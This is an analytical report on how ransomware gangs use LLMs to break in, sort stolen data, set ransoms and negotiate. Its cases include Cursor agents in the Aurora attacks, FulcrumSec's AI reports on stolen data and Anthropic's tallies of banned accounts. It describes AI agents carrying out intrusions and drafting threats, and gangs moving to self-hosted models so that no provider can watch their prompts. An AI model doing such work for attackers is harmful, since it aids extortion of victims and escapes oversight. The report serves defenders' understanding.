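Ynetnews' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack 7 companies* reports that Reuters could not establish whether all of these break-ins ended in stolen data and a demand, or how much the agent had contributed. Aurora later named four of the operator's victims on its leak site. The others may have paid or still been negotiating, or the operator may never have sent them a demand.

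At least one victim paid. CloudSEK used a key inside the encryption program to read the record of a finished negotiation between the operator and a victim, which began with a demand and a deadline and ended in a settlement. The wallet the operator gave for payment held 7 bitcoins when CloudSEK checked, and the firm thinks the money more likely came from several victims than from one. CloudSEK and TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, then identified two confirmed and two probable payments to Aurora. Some of these may have gone to other members of the group. CloudSEK has refused to name the victim whose negotiation it read, so outsiders cannot check whether Cursor was used in that break-in.

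Aurora's members also appear to negotiate how to divide each ransom. The four Aurora payments were split four different ways, from 21/79 to 46/54. CloudSEK notes that gangs that rent out their malware are usually assumed to split each payment between operators and affiliates in a fixed or nearly fixed proportion. Its human sources say that the affiliate negotiates a share for each victim, depending on factors such as the size of the ransom and the victim's revenue.

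The Aurora gang also went through stolen files carefully. DeXpose's *Aurora Ransomware Group Targets Startec Group of Companies* reproduces a leak-site post from May 2026 that lists 25 years of payroll, named passport scans, a cyber-insurance policy and a document submitted to cover losses from business interruption. Conti's friendly contact had once advised that gang to look for insurance papers. The post is far more specific than Conti's list of folder names. An LLM could have produced it quickly from a directory of files, but a patient gang member could also have written it, and there is no evidence of which it was.

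### Breaking in and getting paid

The four cases together are not enough to conclude that AI has solved the problem of breaking in, or that attackers still can't use it to make money from a break-in.

"Solved" leaves out how much the attackers relied on weak defences. In Mexico they exploited known flaws and reused passwords, and Portnox concludes that AI made the attacker faster but made nothing new possible. A water utility in Monterrey with patched systems and well-managed passwords resisted the attacker's attempts to move through its network. Cursor's agent failed at some of its tasks, and JADEPUFFER began its main attack with a password that somebody may have given it.

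The three cases without a confirmed payment have little in common. The Mexican attacker seems not to have tried extortion. The Ethiopian attacker had a ranking and a list of options, and either did not act on them or did so outside the logs. JADEPUFFER made a demand but botched nearly everything around it. Only the JADEPUFFER case shows AI failing at extortion, and it involves a single agent whose instructions are unknown.

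Session logs are also an unreliable record of what attackers earned. CloudSEK learned of the Aurora payment from the negotiation record and Bitcoin's public ledger, and Cursor's chats do not appear to have contributed. If the researchers had found only those chats, Aurora would have looked like another AI-assisted break-in that earned nothing.

Unlike the Ethiopian novice, the Aurora operator belonged to a group with a working encryption program, a negotiation site, a leak site and a network for laundering the proceeds. The novice is not known to have had any of these. Only one of the two is known to have been paid, but the comparison suggests that a lone attacker with an LLM may be held back more by lacking an organisation than by lacking a good estimate of what the files are worth. The Aurora case also shows that a gang can be paid without any visible use of AI to sort files, set ransoms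 or write messages. GTG-2002 is still the better example of one person using AI for all three tasks, though nobody knows what it earned.

### Whose logs come to light

Researchers mostly find the records of people who were careless. Cisco Talos, which has collected a large number of attackers' prompt logs, says it was able to do so because "actors make mistakes". After studying two campaigns in Latin America, Unit 42 concluded that security lapses remain the most reliable way to track less experienced attackers who have started using AI. In an extreme example reported by Help Net Security, the Ethiopian asked Claude to edit a CV containing his full name and education, and later confirmed his home internet address to it.

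Attackers careless enough to let their logs be recovered are probably also bad at extortion, because collecting a ransom requires staying anonymous through days of bargaining and then turning cryptocurrency into cash without being caught. Recovered logs therefore probably understate how often attackers who use AI get paid.

Competent criminals also leave servers open, so the bias is not overwhelming. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes the hackers in Talos's collection as being of all skill levels. According to HEAL Security, analysts at Hunt.io found an established ransomware gang's server open to the internet in March 2026, with evidence that the gang had already used the tools on real victims. The Aurora operator exposed an entire home directory and still collected a ransom. Researchers learned of JADEPUFFER by another route, and if the Langflow server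 was a decoy, it would tend to catch automated attackers that do not look closely at what they have broken into.

What the logs contain may depend more on where they were stored than on who left them there. Talos's logs come from machines that attackers use mainly for hacking, running tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. A gang member could sort files or answer victims through a chatbot's website on a different computer, leaving no trace on the hacking server. The Ethiopian used the same agent for everything, including his CV, and of the three sets of session logs, only his are known to include a valuation of the victims. The Cursor chats may therefore lack monetisation work because Aurora did it by hand or used AI for it elsewhere.

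Timing adds to the problem, because researchers who copy a server in the middle of a campaign will find many break-ins but few settlements. CloudSEK found that between two weeks and a couple of months passed from the Aurora operator's recorded access to a victim's appearance on the leak site. Specialists who negotiate for victims also deal with criminals whose servers nobody finds, since a victim receives the demand however careful the attacker has been.

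## AI in ransom negotiations seen by incident responders

Firms that negotiate for victims can read what a gang sends, even if its servers are well protected, but they rarely see how the gang produced it. GuidePoint Security, one of these firms, reported in July 2026 that it had repeatedly seen gangs use LLMs in negotiations. FulcrumSec used one to analyse stolen data to justify its ransom demand, and DragonForce used one to make its threats sound plausible. GuidePoint has a commercial interest, since it advises victims to hire professional negotiators, but few others have described such messages in detail.

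### FulcrumSec's tour of a victim's databases

FulcrumSec appeared in autumn 2025, and nobody has seen it encrypt a victim's files. According to GuidePoint Security, the group logs in to cloud services with exposed or stolen passwords and access keys. It then searches source code and logs for more keys, and copies whole databases.

In one negotiation, which GuidePoint does not date, the gang explained to a victim step by step how to link a customer's records across several databases. GuidePoint published a re-creation of the message with the details removed. In it, the gang starts from one identifier, finds the internal key attached to it, and uses that key to find bank details, identity documents, income and staff notes about customers' personal troubles. The gang also says the company had disguised some identifiers so weakly that the gang recovered millions of them in minutes. It concedes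 that the company had protected its passwords properly, which makes its other claims easier to believe.

FulcrumSec's message was meant to convince managers that the gang could make sense of stolen data even when it was spread over dozens of tables. The gang based its price on the contents of the databases, whereas GuidePoint says the usual practice is to base it on revenue. A victim can dispute a revenue-based demand by pointing to debts or a bad year, but an accurate inventory of the stolen data is harder to dispute. GuidePoint concludes that FulcrumSec had little incentive to change its position.

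An inventory of stolen files does not by itself determine the ransom, though. GuidePoint gives neither the sum demanded nor a rule for converting records into dollars. According to Malpedia, a reference site on malware and criminal groups, FulcrumSec calculates its demands from the victim's finances. The group may therefore set its ransoms much as Conti did and use the contents of the files to justify them.

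### Inferring AI use from a message

GuidePoint inferred that FulcrumSec used AI because the group's analysis was more complex than its earlier work, the talks seemed too short for a person to have untangled the databases, and the English was clearer than that of most gangs whose members are not native speakers. Each of these could have another explanation. GuidePoint did not see the group use an LLM and cannot say which one it was.

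The re-created message weakens the argument that complexity points to AI use. In it, the gang says that nearly every table shares a single key because the company's own analysts need to join them. If that is accurate, someone used to working with databases could have found the link without AI, and FulcrumSec regularly steals databases.

The short talks suggest the gang used AI only if it began analysing the data when the talks began. Malpedia reports that FulcrumSec claims to spend months analysing stolen data before it contacts a victim. It may be exaggerating, but even a few weeks would have given a person enough time to do the analysis.

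GuidePoint also notes in the same report that FulcrumSec sometimes uses British spelling and may have English speakers among its members. Analysts used to treat clumsy English as a hint about where a gang came from, and even Google Translate left recognisable traces. An LLM can remove those traces, so fluent English may now come from a native speaker or a model, and a reader usually can't tell which.

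GuidePoint is still probably right, mainly because FulcrumSec has said in two other cases that it uses AI on stolen data. Gangs exaggerate, but there is little reason to doubt this claim because running an LLM over files is cheap and easy. It is much harder to establish what the LLM added.

### Avnet and the report made during the theft

Avnet, an American electronics distributor, discovered an intrusion in September 2025. In CRN's *Avnet Confirms Data Breach Involving Internal Sales Tool Information*, the company says outsiders had accessed cloud storage behind a European sales tool and would struggle to make sense of the data without the tool. BornCity's *Electronics distributor Avnet confirms data leak (Sept. 2025)* (2025) describes opening some of the gang's samples and finding customer data in plain text.

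The account of how AI was used comes from the gang, FulcrumSec. RansomLook's *Fulcrumsec*, a page that tracks the group's posts, reproduces its claim to have stolen more than 1.1 terabytes of compressed data. FulcrumSec says it used OpenAI keys stolen from Avnet to generate a report on the data while it was still copying the files, and that the report covers about 85% of the total. According to BornCity, the gang called the report "rough" and said it had also used the keys to create scripts for finding and copying data. If so, the gang used the same AI service to help steal the data and to sort through it.

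*Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) recounts that, besides the report for Avnet, FulcrumSec sent a package to vx-underground, a malware archive that also publishes news of breaches. It included a complete file listing, an explanation of what the files contained, images of them, the gang's motives and the story behind its logo. Vx-underground remarked that the gang had done all the research and writing for it. A Conti member once boasted of a journalist who would help intimidate victims for a share of the ransom, whereas FulcrumSec makes its thefts easy to write about. This is a fairly clear case of AI saving labour, and the result served as publicity.

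FulcrumSec does not seem to have been paid. In a post on RansomLook, the gang accuses Avnet of making repeated low offers and stalling during three weeks of talks. It then offers the data to a single buyer, without naming one, and says it would rather sell for less than Avnet had offered. If Avnet did make those offers, it was willing to pay something, and the gang may have lost a ransom by refusing to lower its demand.

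### Novo Nordisk and the $25 million demand

Novo Nordisk (2026), the Danish maker of Ozempic and Wegovy, announced on 11 June that someone had gained unauthorised access to a limited number of its internal systems. DataBreaches.Net, a blog that often corresponds with hackers, covers the company's statement and FulcrumSec's account in *FulcrumSec Leaks Novo Nordisk Data After $25M Demand Goes Unpaid*. The company and FulcrumSec agree that the stolen data included records of clinical-trial participants, identified by codes instead of names.

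Most of the rest comes from FulcrumSec, which claims to have spent about two and a half months in the company's systems and taken 1.3 terabytes in 700,717 files, including material on five undisclosed drug programmes and several private AI models. Reuters, in a report carried by Insurance Journal (2026), could not immediately verify the data. It quoted Thomas Willkan, head of research at the security firm Lab-1, who has followed the group closely and finds its claims "usually quite legit".

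Uren reports that the gang FulcrumSec told DataBreaches.Net it had used a team of AI agents to analyse Novo Nordisk's private models. The gang believed the stolen data could save a competitor three to five years of development. Uren does not describe how the agents did the analysis. Only a specialist in drug development could judge whether the estimate is reasonable.

The estimate also doesn't explain the price. Three to five years of drug development would be worth far more than $25 million to a large competitor willing to use stolen research. The estimate made the demand look modest, but the gang is very unlikely to have based the demand on it. A different hacker, calling himself TheUSERS007, claimed to have broken into the same company in early June and demanded $50 million. Information Age's *Ozempic maker Novo Nordisk hit with US$25m ransom* reports that this demand, though twice as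 large, was for a smaller set of data. This suggests that the contents of stolen files only loosely determine the price.

Novo Nordisk paid neither demand. HIPAA Journal reports that it refused the larger one. Paganini (2026) reports in *FulcrumSec Targets Novo Nordisk, Leaks Clinical and Research Data* that talks with FulcrumSec began on 1 June and the first leaks came on 15 June. Information Age puts the initial dump at 264 gigabytes. Paubox's *Fulcrumsec leaks Novo Nordisk's alleged AI and ML ecosystem* reports that a later release allegedly contained 30 AI models and 70 datasets.

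FulcrumSec said it would withhold information on employees, doctors, trial patients and factory equipment as part of a "harm-reduction strategy". GuidePoint, which reports at least one refusal to publish data for the sake of innocent people, thinks the group wants to look magnanimous. A gang gains no leverage from files it has promised never to publish, so whatever the AI agents found, FulcrumSec gave up the kind of threat that Zolotarjovs had made with children's health records.

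### Whether FulcrumSec's victims pay

A third well-known victim, the British airport operator Manchester Airports Group, also seems to have refused. Waqas (2026), in *FulcrumSec Leaks Manchester Airports Group Customer and Booking Data*, reports that the gang published customer profiles and travel records after saying the operator had rejected its demand. CircleID's *FulcrumSec Claims 86 GB Data Theft in Manchester Airports Breach* notes that the operator confirmed a breach but not the gang's account of its scale.

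These refusals are weak evidence of the group's income. Gangs publish the names of victims who do not pay and usually keep quiet about those who do, so the public cases would mostly be refusals even if FulcrumSec were earning a lot. ransomware.live's *Fulcrumsec* listed 30 victims by late November 2026, but that figure counts the gang's public claims, not its failures or successes. Uren writes that FulcrumSec and DragonForce both sometimes get paid, and GuidePoint implies the same of FulcrumSec, but neither source names a case or a sum.

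FulcrumSec has kept going for more than a year, so some victims have probably paid. Finding out whether AI made them pay more would require comparing similar victims who did and did not receive an AI analysis, which GuidePoint does not do. Uren sees the group as trying to earn more from each victim while others use AI to hack more often. This describes FulcrumSec's strategy well but does not show that it works.

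There is better evidence that AI saves FulcrumSec work. Red Piranha's *Threat Intelligence Report April 28* (2026) counts at least 21 new and republished victims that the group posted on one day in April, and finds no sign that the group recruits affiliates. GuidePoint assesses that FulcrumSec relies heavily on LLMs to read large volumes of data and summarise the most sensitive findings for victims and for its leak site. Summarising 21 large thefts by hand would keep several people busy, though the group may have had months to prepare the batch.

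### DragonForce's lawyers

DragonForce, a larger gang that rents its ransomware to affiliates, has told victims that it has lawyers on staff, and it makes the same claim in advertisements to affiliates. GuidePoint says the claim is meant to suggest that the gang understands which authorities a victim must notify and what a leak could cost the victim in court. GuidePoint considers the claim almost certainly false and believes that the "lawyer" is an LLM.

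GuidePoint's reasoning is sensible but indirect. The company does not reproduce any of the legal text or say how it ruled out a human author. A criminal can claim to employ a lawyer without using an LLM, and can copy a threatening paragraph about data-protection fines from a law firm's website. An LLM becomes useful when the victim replies with a question, because it can produce a fluent answer about the victim's industry and country within seconds.

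DragonForce had been selling something similar for almost a year. Trend Micro's *Ransomware Spotlight* (2025) describes a "data analysis service" that the gang launched in August 2025 for affiliates whose victims have revenue of at least $15 million. The service audits the victim and the stolen data, and supplies phone scripts, draft letters to management and pseudo-legal advice. Trend Micro does not mention AI, although an LLM can draft all of these documents.

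The fee for the service ranges from nothing to 23% of the ransom. DragonForce normally lets affiliates keep up to 80%, so the highest fee would reduce that share to 57%. At the usual 80%, an affiliate would get $440,000 of Ostrey's $550,000 ransom. To earn as much after paying the highest fee, the affiliate would need Ostrey to pay about $772,000, or 40% more. Affiliates who paid the full fee would therefore have to expect the service to greatly increase either the ransom or the chance of getting one. But Trend Micro does not report how many affiliates bought the service or what they gained, and a fee that starts at zero looks partly like a way to attract recruits.

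If GuidePoint is right, DragonForce uses an LLM as a cheap imitation of legal expertise it never had, to impress both victims and affiliates. The fake lawyer does not quite replace labour, because few gangs would have hired a real one.

### GLOBAL's negotiation chatbot

*GLOBAL GROUP* (Büyükkaya, 2025) reported in July 2025 that a new ransomware gang was offering its affiliates AI-driven negotiation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Group Uses AI Chatbot to Intensify Pressure on Victims* describes how it was meant to work. A chatbot greets the victim on the gang's negotiation page, where a timer counts down and the victim can upload an encrypted file to test whether the gang can unlock it. The affiliate can watch the conversation from a phone and step in.

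Using a chatbot to negotiate ransoms is the most direct attempt to replace negotiating staff. Conti's managers staggered shifts so that somebody could always answer a victim. A chatbot would always be available, in any common language, at almost no cost. OffSeq's *Emerging Ransomware-as-a-Service, Supporting AI Driven Negotiation and Mobile Control Panel* adds in its summary that a chatbot would help affiliates who do not speak English.

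Analysts read chats in which the GLOBAL gang demanded up to 9.5 bitcoins, then worth about $1 million. Such chats show what the gang demanded, but not necessarily who typed the messages or what the victim paid. In IT Brew's *Ransomware actors pitch automated chatbots* (2025), people who deal with gangs gave different answers about whether negotiation chatbots were in use. James Turgal of the security firm Optiv said a few gangs had them. Grayson North, who works on negotiations at GuidePoint, had received messages that read like an LLM's but had not yet encountered a chatbot. He suspected that gangs were still working out whether chatbots were worth the effort.

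Gangs had reason to hesitate, because a ransom chatbot's mistake could lose them most of a million dollars, far more than the refund a shop might lose through a support chatbot's error. North joked about asking a badly trained bot for the decryption key for one penny, though he would not recommend trying. A bot may also be less responsive to the appeals that negotiators use with people, such as pleas that the victim is a small family firm. That could help the gang hold out for more, or it could end talks in which a person would have accepted a lower offer.

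As of August 2025, there was better evidence that GLOBAL advertised its chatbot than that the chatbot worked in negotiations. The gang was competing for affiliates and offered them 85% of each ransom. Its promise to handle the tedious conversations with victims would also appeal to affiliates who prefer to work on break-ins.

### Leak Bazaar and selling to somebody else

A gang whose victim refuses to pay can still try to sell the data. Leak Bazaar, a market for stolen data, opened in March 2026. Data triage could matter more in such sales than in ransom negotiations, because a victim has its own copy of the files, while a buyer needs to be told what they contain. FulcrumSec attempted this kind of sale when it offered Avnet's data to a single buyer, with a directory listing for serious bidders and the AI-written report to help advertise the data.

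Leak Bazaar was tiny in its early weeks. Red Piranha attributes 0.53% of one week's publicly listed victims to it. That works out to one victim, since FulcrumSec's 21 victims made up 11.11% of the same total. Red Piranha reports no sale and does not connect the market with AI, so it would be a guess to say that AI has increased Leak Bazaar's takings or sorted its stolen files.

Specialists were already offering to make money from data that other criminals had stolen before Leak Bazaar opened. Sophos' *Ransomware groups evolve affiliate models* describes one such service, which the Anubis gang began advertising in February 2025. The service helps criminals extort victims they have already compromised, in return for half the proceeds. Sophos describes it as a way to attract affiliates. An LLM might let one specialist handle more customers, or let those customers do the work themselves.

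### When the gang's analysis is wrong

Suppose the gang that robbed Ostrey runs an LLM over the 600 gigabytes and tells Ostrey in a report that it holds the bank details of 60,000 people. Ostrey sells valves to other businesses. The table behind this claim lists 60,000 payments to a few hundred suppliers over many years, and the LLM has counted each payment as a person. The report looks authoritative because it includes the table's real name and a few genuine account numbers. Ostrey's managers have three days and do not yet know what the intruders took.

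Victims who are misled about what was stolen might pay far more than the data justifies, or alarm customers who were never affected. The gang might be misled too. If it wrongly believes that it holds 60,000 people's bank details, it may reject an offer it should have accepted, and both sides lose. FulcrumSec's superlatives are a milder version of the problem. GuidePoint found that the group repeatedly described breaches as the worst it had ever seen, so a victim learns little from the description.

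A report can also mislead by leaving something out. FulcrumSec estimated that its report on Avnet covered about 85% of the data, so the report could not show that the remaining 15% was harmless. If a report on Ostrey's files left out the one damaging email in an executive's archive, the managers might refuse to pay, believing the gang had found nothing serious, and the gang might then publish the email.

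Legal claims are especially risky because the details are easy to get slightly wrong. GuidePoint explains that American listed companies must disclose a serious cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. An LLM that counted the four days from the theft would give the victim a false deadline. The managers might then rush to settle to avoid a penalty they did not face, though a company lawyer could quickly correct the error.

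Companies that never lost access to their own data, such as Avnet, are well placed to check such claims. FulcrumSec's explanation of how to link customers' records was easy to test because each step referred to tables in the victim's own databases. FulcrumSec also claimed that Novo Nordisk's data would save a competitor three to five years, which was not easy to test. North suggests asking a gang for a listing of the stolen files or proof that it has a specific one. That would catch a gang that was bluffing about the theft. But a genuine file does not prove that an LLM has understood it, so Ostrey would still have to count the suppliers in the payments table.

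## Which attack stages AI is used in, counted across many attackers

GTG-2002 and FulcrumSec attracted attention because they were unusual, so they are a poor guide to how most attackers use AI. In 2026 Anthropic labelled the activity of hundreds of accounts it had banned, and Verizon used most of the same data in its annual report on breaches. The counts show that many attackers used AI to write malware and few used it late in an attack. They include no figure for extortion, and most monetisation work would not show up under these labels even if it were common.

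### 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. From all the accounts banned for this in that year, the researchers kept only those with enough detail to match against ATT&CK. This selection probably favours technical work, because an attacker who asks for a password-stealing program leaves much more of that detail than one who pastes in a company's financial accounts and asks for a summary.

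The researchers summarized each account's activity, then matched each action in the summary to a technique in ATT&CK, which groups techniques under 14 broader goals called tactics. This gave 13,873 observations, about 17 per account. If a summary left out a request to draft a ransom note, the count would omit it too.

The most quoted result is that 560 accounts (67.3%) used Claude to write malware. A wider category, developing any kind of attack tool, includes 574 accounts (69%). Guru and colleagues give some results as a share of accounts and others as a share of observations, which makes the figures easy to misread.

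| Activity | Share of accounts | Share of observations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% | not given |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% | not given |
| Gathering data from a machine | 55.9% | not given |
| Moving through a network | 6.5% | 0.7% |
| Copying data out | not given | 2.8% |
| Impact (damage, disruption or financial theft) | not given | 2.8% |

The 67.3% for malware and the 2.8% for impact count different things, so they don't show that malware is 24 times as common. Moving through a network is the only activity in the table with both kinds of percentage, and its two figures differ widely.

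The 55.9% for gathering data isn't necessarily evidence of data triage. It refers to the ATT&CK technique Data from Local System, which covers collecting files and other data from a computer. An attacker who had Claude write a program that grabs files could get this label whether or not anyone read what the program took. The program that stole passwords from the Ostrey employee's home computer would qualify. Counting such programs would explain why more than half of the accounts have the label when so few used Claude to move around inside a network.

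### What "deeper in the attack" means

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the study, concludes that attackers are increasingly using AI "deeper in the attack life cycle". Between the first and second halves of the year, account discovery rose 8.9% and phishing fell 8.6%. Account discovery means finding out which user accounts exist on a network after breaking in. At Ostrey, the gang would have done this before copying any files.

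The full study also reports a 6.2% rise in automated exfiltration (copying data out by script) and a 12% fall in the development of attack tools. Exfiltration is the last attack stage for which the study reports a rise, and it is still part of the theft. "Deeper" therefore refers to going further into the victim's network, not to what attackers did with the data afterwards.

The changes may also be smaller than they sound. Guru and colleagues report changes in "occurrences" without giving the numbers before and after. These are probably relative changes, because elsewhere they write "percentage points" when they mean points. If so, for every 100 observations of account discovery in the first half, there were about 109 in the second. They don't say how many accounts were in each half, so part of the rise could reflect more accounts. They call the shift "subtle" and report that late-stage techniques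 remained a small share throughout.

Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding together the attacker's threat profile, Claude's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56%, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Accounts that used Claude to move through networks had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of that gap exists because the scoring gives such techniques the most weight. The score is meant to show which accounts defenders should worry about, not to predict whether an attack will succeed or how much money it will make.

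### Where extortion would appear in ATT&CK

ATT&CK has no separate entry for extortion. It falls under Financial Theft, an impact technique that also covers bank hacking, business email fraud and cryptocurrency theft. Guru and colleagues' written analysis gives no figure for Financial Theft, only the 2.8% for the impact tactic as a whole, or about 390 observations. Those also include encrypting files, wiping them and knocking services offline, so at most about 390 observations involve extortion, and probably far fewer.

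Even an exact count of Financial Theft would not separate the three monetisation tasks. Suppose the gang that robbed Ostrey had used Claude for all three, starting with a request to find the most damaging contracts among the 600 gigabytes. ATT&CK mainly covers preparing an attack and acting on a victim's systems, but the gang would be reading these files on its own computer. An analyst would have to stretch a label such as Data from Local System to fit the request, or leave it out.

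Next, the gang has Claude work out what Ostrey can afford. If the gang researched Ostrey's revenue before the break-in, the analyst could record this as gathering information about the victim organisation, a label that also fits research for a phishing email. If the gang worked from the stolen accounts, the nearest label is Financial Theft. The analyst would also use that label for the ransom note and every message in the negotiation. Several days of AI-assisted extortion might therefore look the same in the data as one fake invoice.

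Guru and colleagues criticize ATT&CK for having no entries for an AI agent chaining attack steps or deciding what to do next. The spies of GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, no more than many medium-risk accounts, yet received the maximum risk score because of how independently Claude worked. Anthropic is discussing changes with MITRE. Its proposed additions would record autonomy, but a gang that used a chatbot to read stolen contracts would still be missing from the count.

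### Verizon's figures on the same attackers

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 and draws on police forces, forensic firms, law firms and insurers. However, Anthropic supplied the report's best-known figures on attackers' use of AI, based on 11 months of its own data covering 793 attackers. Anthropic later added a twelfth month of data for the study of 832 accounts, so Verizon's figures do not independently confirm Anthropic's findings.

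According to Insurance Journal, the median attacker sought AI help with 15 techniques, and some with 40 or 50. Verizon's own web page gives this figure as "15%" of techniques, a share instead of a count per attacker. TechTarget reports that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. This supports Verizon's conclusion that AI's main effect is "currently operational", meaning that attackers use AI to automate and scale up techniques that defenders already know how to detect.

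That conclusion is reasonable for break-ins but is of limited use for understanding extortion. Threatening to publish stolen files is an old technique, so a gang that used AI to read every file it took would count as doing nothing unusual. CGTN (2026) reports that Verizon warned its assessment might already be obsolete. The data did not cover Mythos, a more capable model that Anthropic announced in April 2026.

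Verizon reports that nearly 70% of ransomware victims did not pay, and that the median payment among those who did was $139,875, down from $150,000 a year earlier. The payment figures describe victims and the AI figures describe Claude accounts, which Anthropic has anonymised, so outsiders cannot match the two to find out whether attackers who used AI did better.

### Figures that are too broad

The security firm ReliaQuest has reported that 80% of ransomware services offer automation or AI. Automation includes scripts that encrypt every machine in a network, which gangs had long before ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't show how many services, if any, use an LLM to sort stolen files. It also covers only what the services offer. Advertising a feature is little evidence that it is used, as GLOBAL's negotiation chatbot shows.

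Surveys of victims have a similar problem. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* covers an October 2026 report by the security firm Semperis, which polled 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries. Of the victims surveyed, 84% said criminals had used AI in the attacks. A respondent might say this because of a well-written phishing email. GuidePoint's professional negotiators could only infer AI use from a gang's messages, so an ordinary IT department is unlikely to know whether an LLM picked out its files or set its ransom.

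AAP's *IBM Study* reports that one in four malicious breaches were AI-enabled. IBM and Semperis looked at different groups, so their figures need not agree, but the gap between 25% and 84% suggests that the result depends heavily on what each counted as AI use.

### Extortion cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report

Case reports describe what attackers did without reducing it to labels. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and states that they are not typical, so they are weak evidence of how common any practice is. In at least two of them, attackers tried to get money for stolen data.

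One case involves people Anthropic suspects of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to leak it unless the victim pays. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press the company to pay. In another theft, AI agents did nearly all the work as an affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

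However, the work in the token theft was technical, and Anthropic does not describe Claude setting a ransom or writing to a victim for these affiliates. Besides extortion, the affiliates made money by selling data and access and by stealing funds directly. One claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that he or she had broken into and extorted.

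In the other case, GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, stole about 26 gigabytes from one victim and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million, either through extortion or by selling the data. That is several times what GTG-2002 typically demanded. Anthropic does not say how the criminal chose the sum or whether Claude was involved in choosing it.

The clearest examples of sorting stolen data come from attackers who were not seeking a ransom. A French-speaking hacktivist, working alone, used Claude to build a search engine that combined newly stolen records with older leaks. It held tens of millions of rows and let visitors search by name for people connected with a political movement. A Russian espionage group used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Extortionists would look for different things in the files, but these cases suggest that by 2026 the volume of data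 was no longer much of an obstacle to sorting it.

Anthropic concludes that people remain "heavily involved" in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from what they find. It also argues that AI lowers the cost of an attack but leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged. If so, criminals gain mainly by attacking more victims, including some who were previously not worth the effort. Anthropic gives no figures for what any of these attackers earned, so this is a judgement.

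### What Talos and Google saw

Cisco Talos studied AI session logs left on attackers' machines and found three broad uses, which were writing malicious software, scaling up criminal operations and looking for software flaws. None of the cases it describes is data extortion. They include flooding websites with traffic, a bulk-mail operation, cryptocurrency mining on other people's computers and a chatbot for scams. Talos says it tried to cover the breadth of what it found, so the absence of extortion suggests that it was rare in the collection. But Talos does not publish the number of logs or count the cases of each kind, and a gang may use other machines for the work of making money from a break-in.

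The case closest to triage involved a French-speaking attacker who used AI to help build a system for harvesting passwords and access keys from web servers. Talos found output from 54 targets. The system sorted stolen keys by the service they opened and tested whether they worked. The attacker had other tools for sending bulk email and checking the balances of cryptocurrency wallets. This approach can find what is valuable in stolen data only where a program can test the result.

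Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report draws on Mandiant's incident response work, misuse of Gemini and Google's own research, so it offers a check on Anthropic's count using different data. It lists 13 ATT&CK techniques that attackers had directly improved with AI. Nine concern researching targets or preparing tools, and none concerns data collection, exfiltration or impact. This fits the general pattern in Anthropic's data. However, the list shows which techniques Google saw but not how often, and it uses the same labels as Anthropic's count. Mandiant's staff also work mainly from evidence on the victim's side, which would not show a gang reading files on its own computers.

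Google's later reports focus on how independently AI works. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the September findings that attackers were moving from simple prompts to agents and stealing access to paid AI services. The November report from Google Threat Intelligence Group opens with attackers deploying groups of agents that work together. Agents can work with a high degree of independence at any stage of an attack, so this trend does not show whether AI use is spreading from break-ins to extortion.

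### Faster ransomware work, and models nobody can watch

*LLMs & Ransomware*, by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security firm SentinelOne, concludes that LLMs are speeding up ransomware work without fundamentally transforming it. Unlike the ATT&CK counts, it names data triage and negotiation among the tasks that have sped up. In one of its examples, a Russian-speaking criminal might overlook a file called "Rechnung", German for "invoice", whereas an LLM can search for financial documents in many languages at once.

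SentinelLABS calls the gains "measurable" but publishes no measurements. The evidence it documents on monetisation comes mainly from GTG-2002 and from GLOBAL's advertisement, which promised a chat that would tailor its messages to a victim's revenue and past public behaviour. The conclusion is best read as the opinion of researchers who know ransomware gangs well.

The distinction between speeding up attacks and transforming them fits some tasks better than others. Gangs were already writing malware and phishing emails, so an LLM that helps them do this faster speeds up existing work. But a usable summary of 600 gigabytes would be new for a gang that had always left most of its stolen files unread. SentinelLABS notes that a well-resourced group could have carried out each step of the GTG-2002 campaign without AI, but would have needed far more people.

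SentinelLABS also says outsiders' understanding of how criminals use LLMs is "severely limited", because most information comes from AI companies and occasionally from victims who find traces. It expects the most capable gangs to move to open models they run themselves, where no AI company can read the prompts or ban the account. The sorting that a member of The Gentlemen proposed to do with Qwen would not have appeared in Anthropic's 832 accounts.

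This blind spot probably distorts our view of monetisation more than our view of break-ins. An intruder has to enter the victim's network, where investigators may find AI-written code or an agent's commands, whichever model produced them. But a gang can sort stolen files entirely on its own hardware, and the most the victim sees is a ransom note that seems unusually well informed.

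## Experiments on sorting stolen data and writing ransom notes

Investigators can't watch a gang sort files on its own computers, but researchers can give a model a set of files and count what it picks out. They did this in two 2025 studies of extortion. In one, they ran LLMs over half a million real emails, and in the other, they built a ransomware prototype that chose files and wrote ransom notes on test machines. Newer models have since surpassed those used in both studies, but researchers have tested the newer ones mostly for other purposes, such as legal document review and online privacy, so those results apply only partly to extortion.

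### Precision and recall

Researchers usually score this kind of sorting with two numbers. Precision is the share of flagged files that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant files that the tool flags. Suppose Ostrey's servers hold 100 damaging files and a tool searching for them flags 80 files, of which 60 are damaging. Its precision is 60/80, or 75%, and its recall is 60/100, or 60%.

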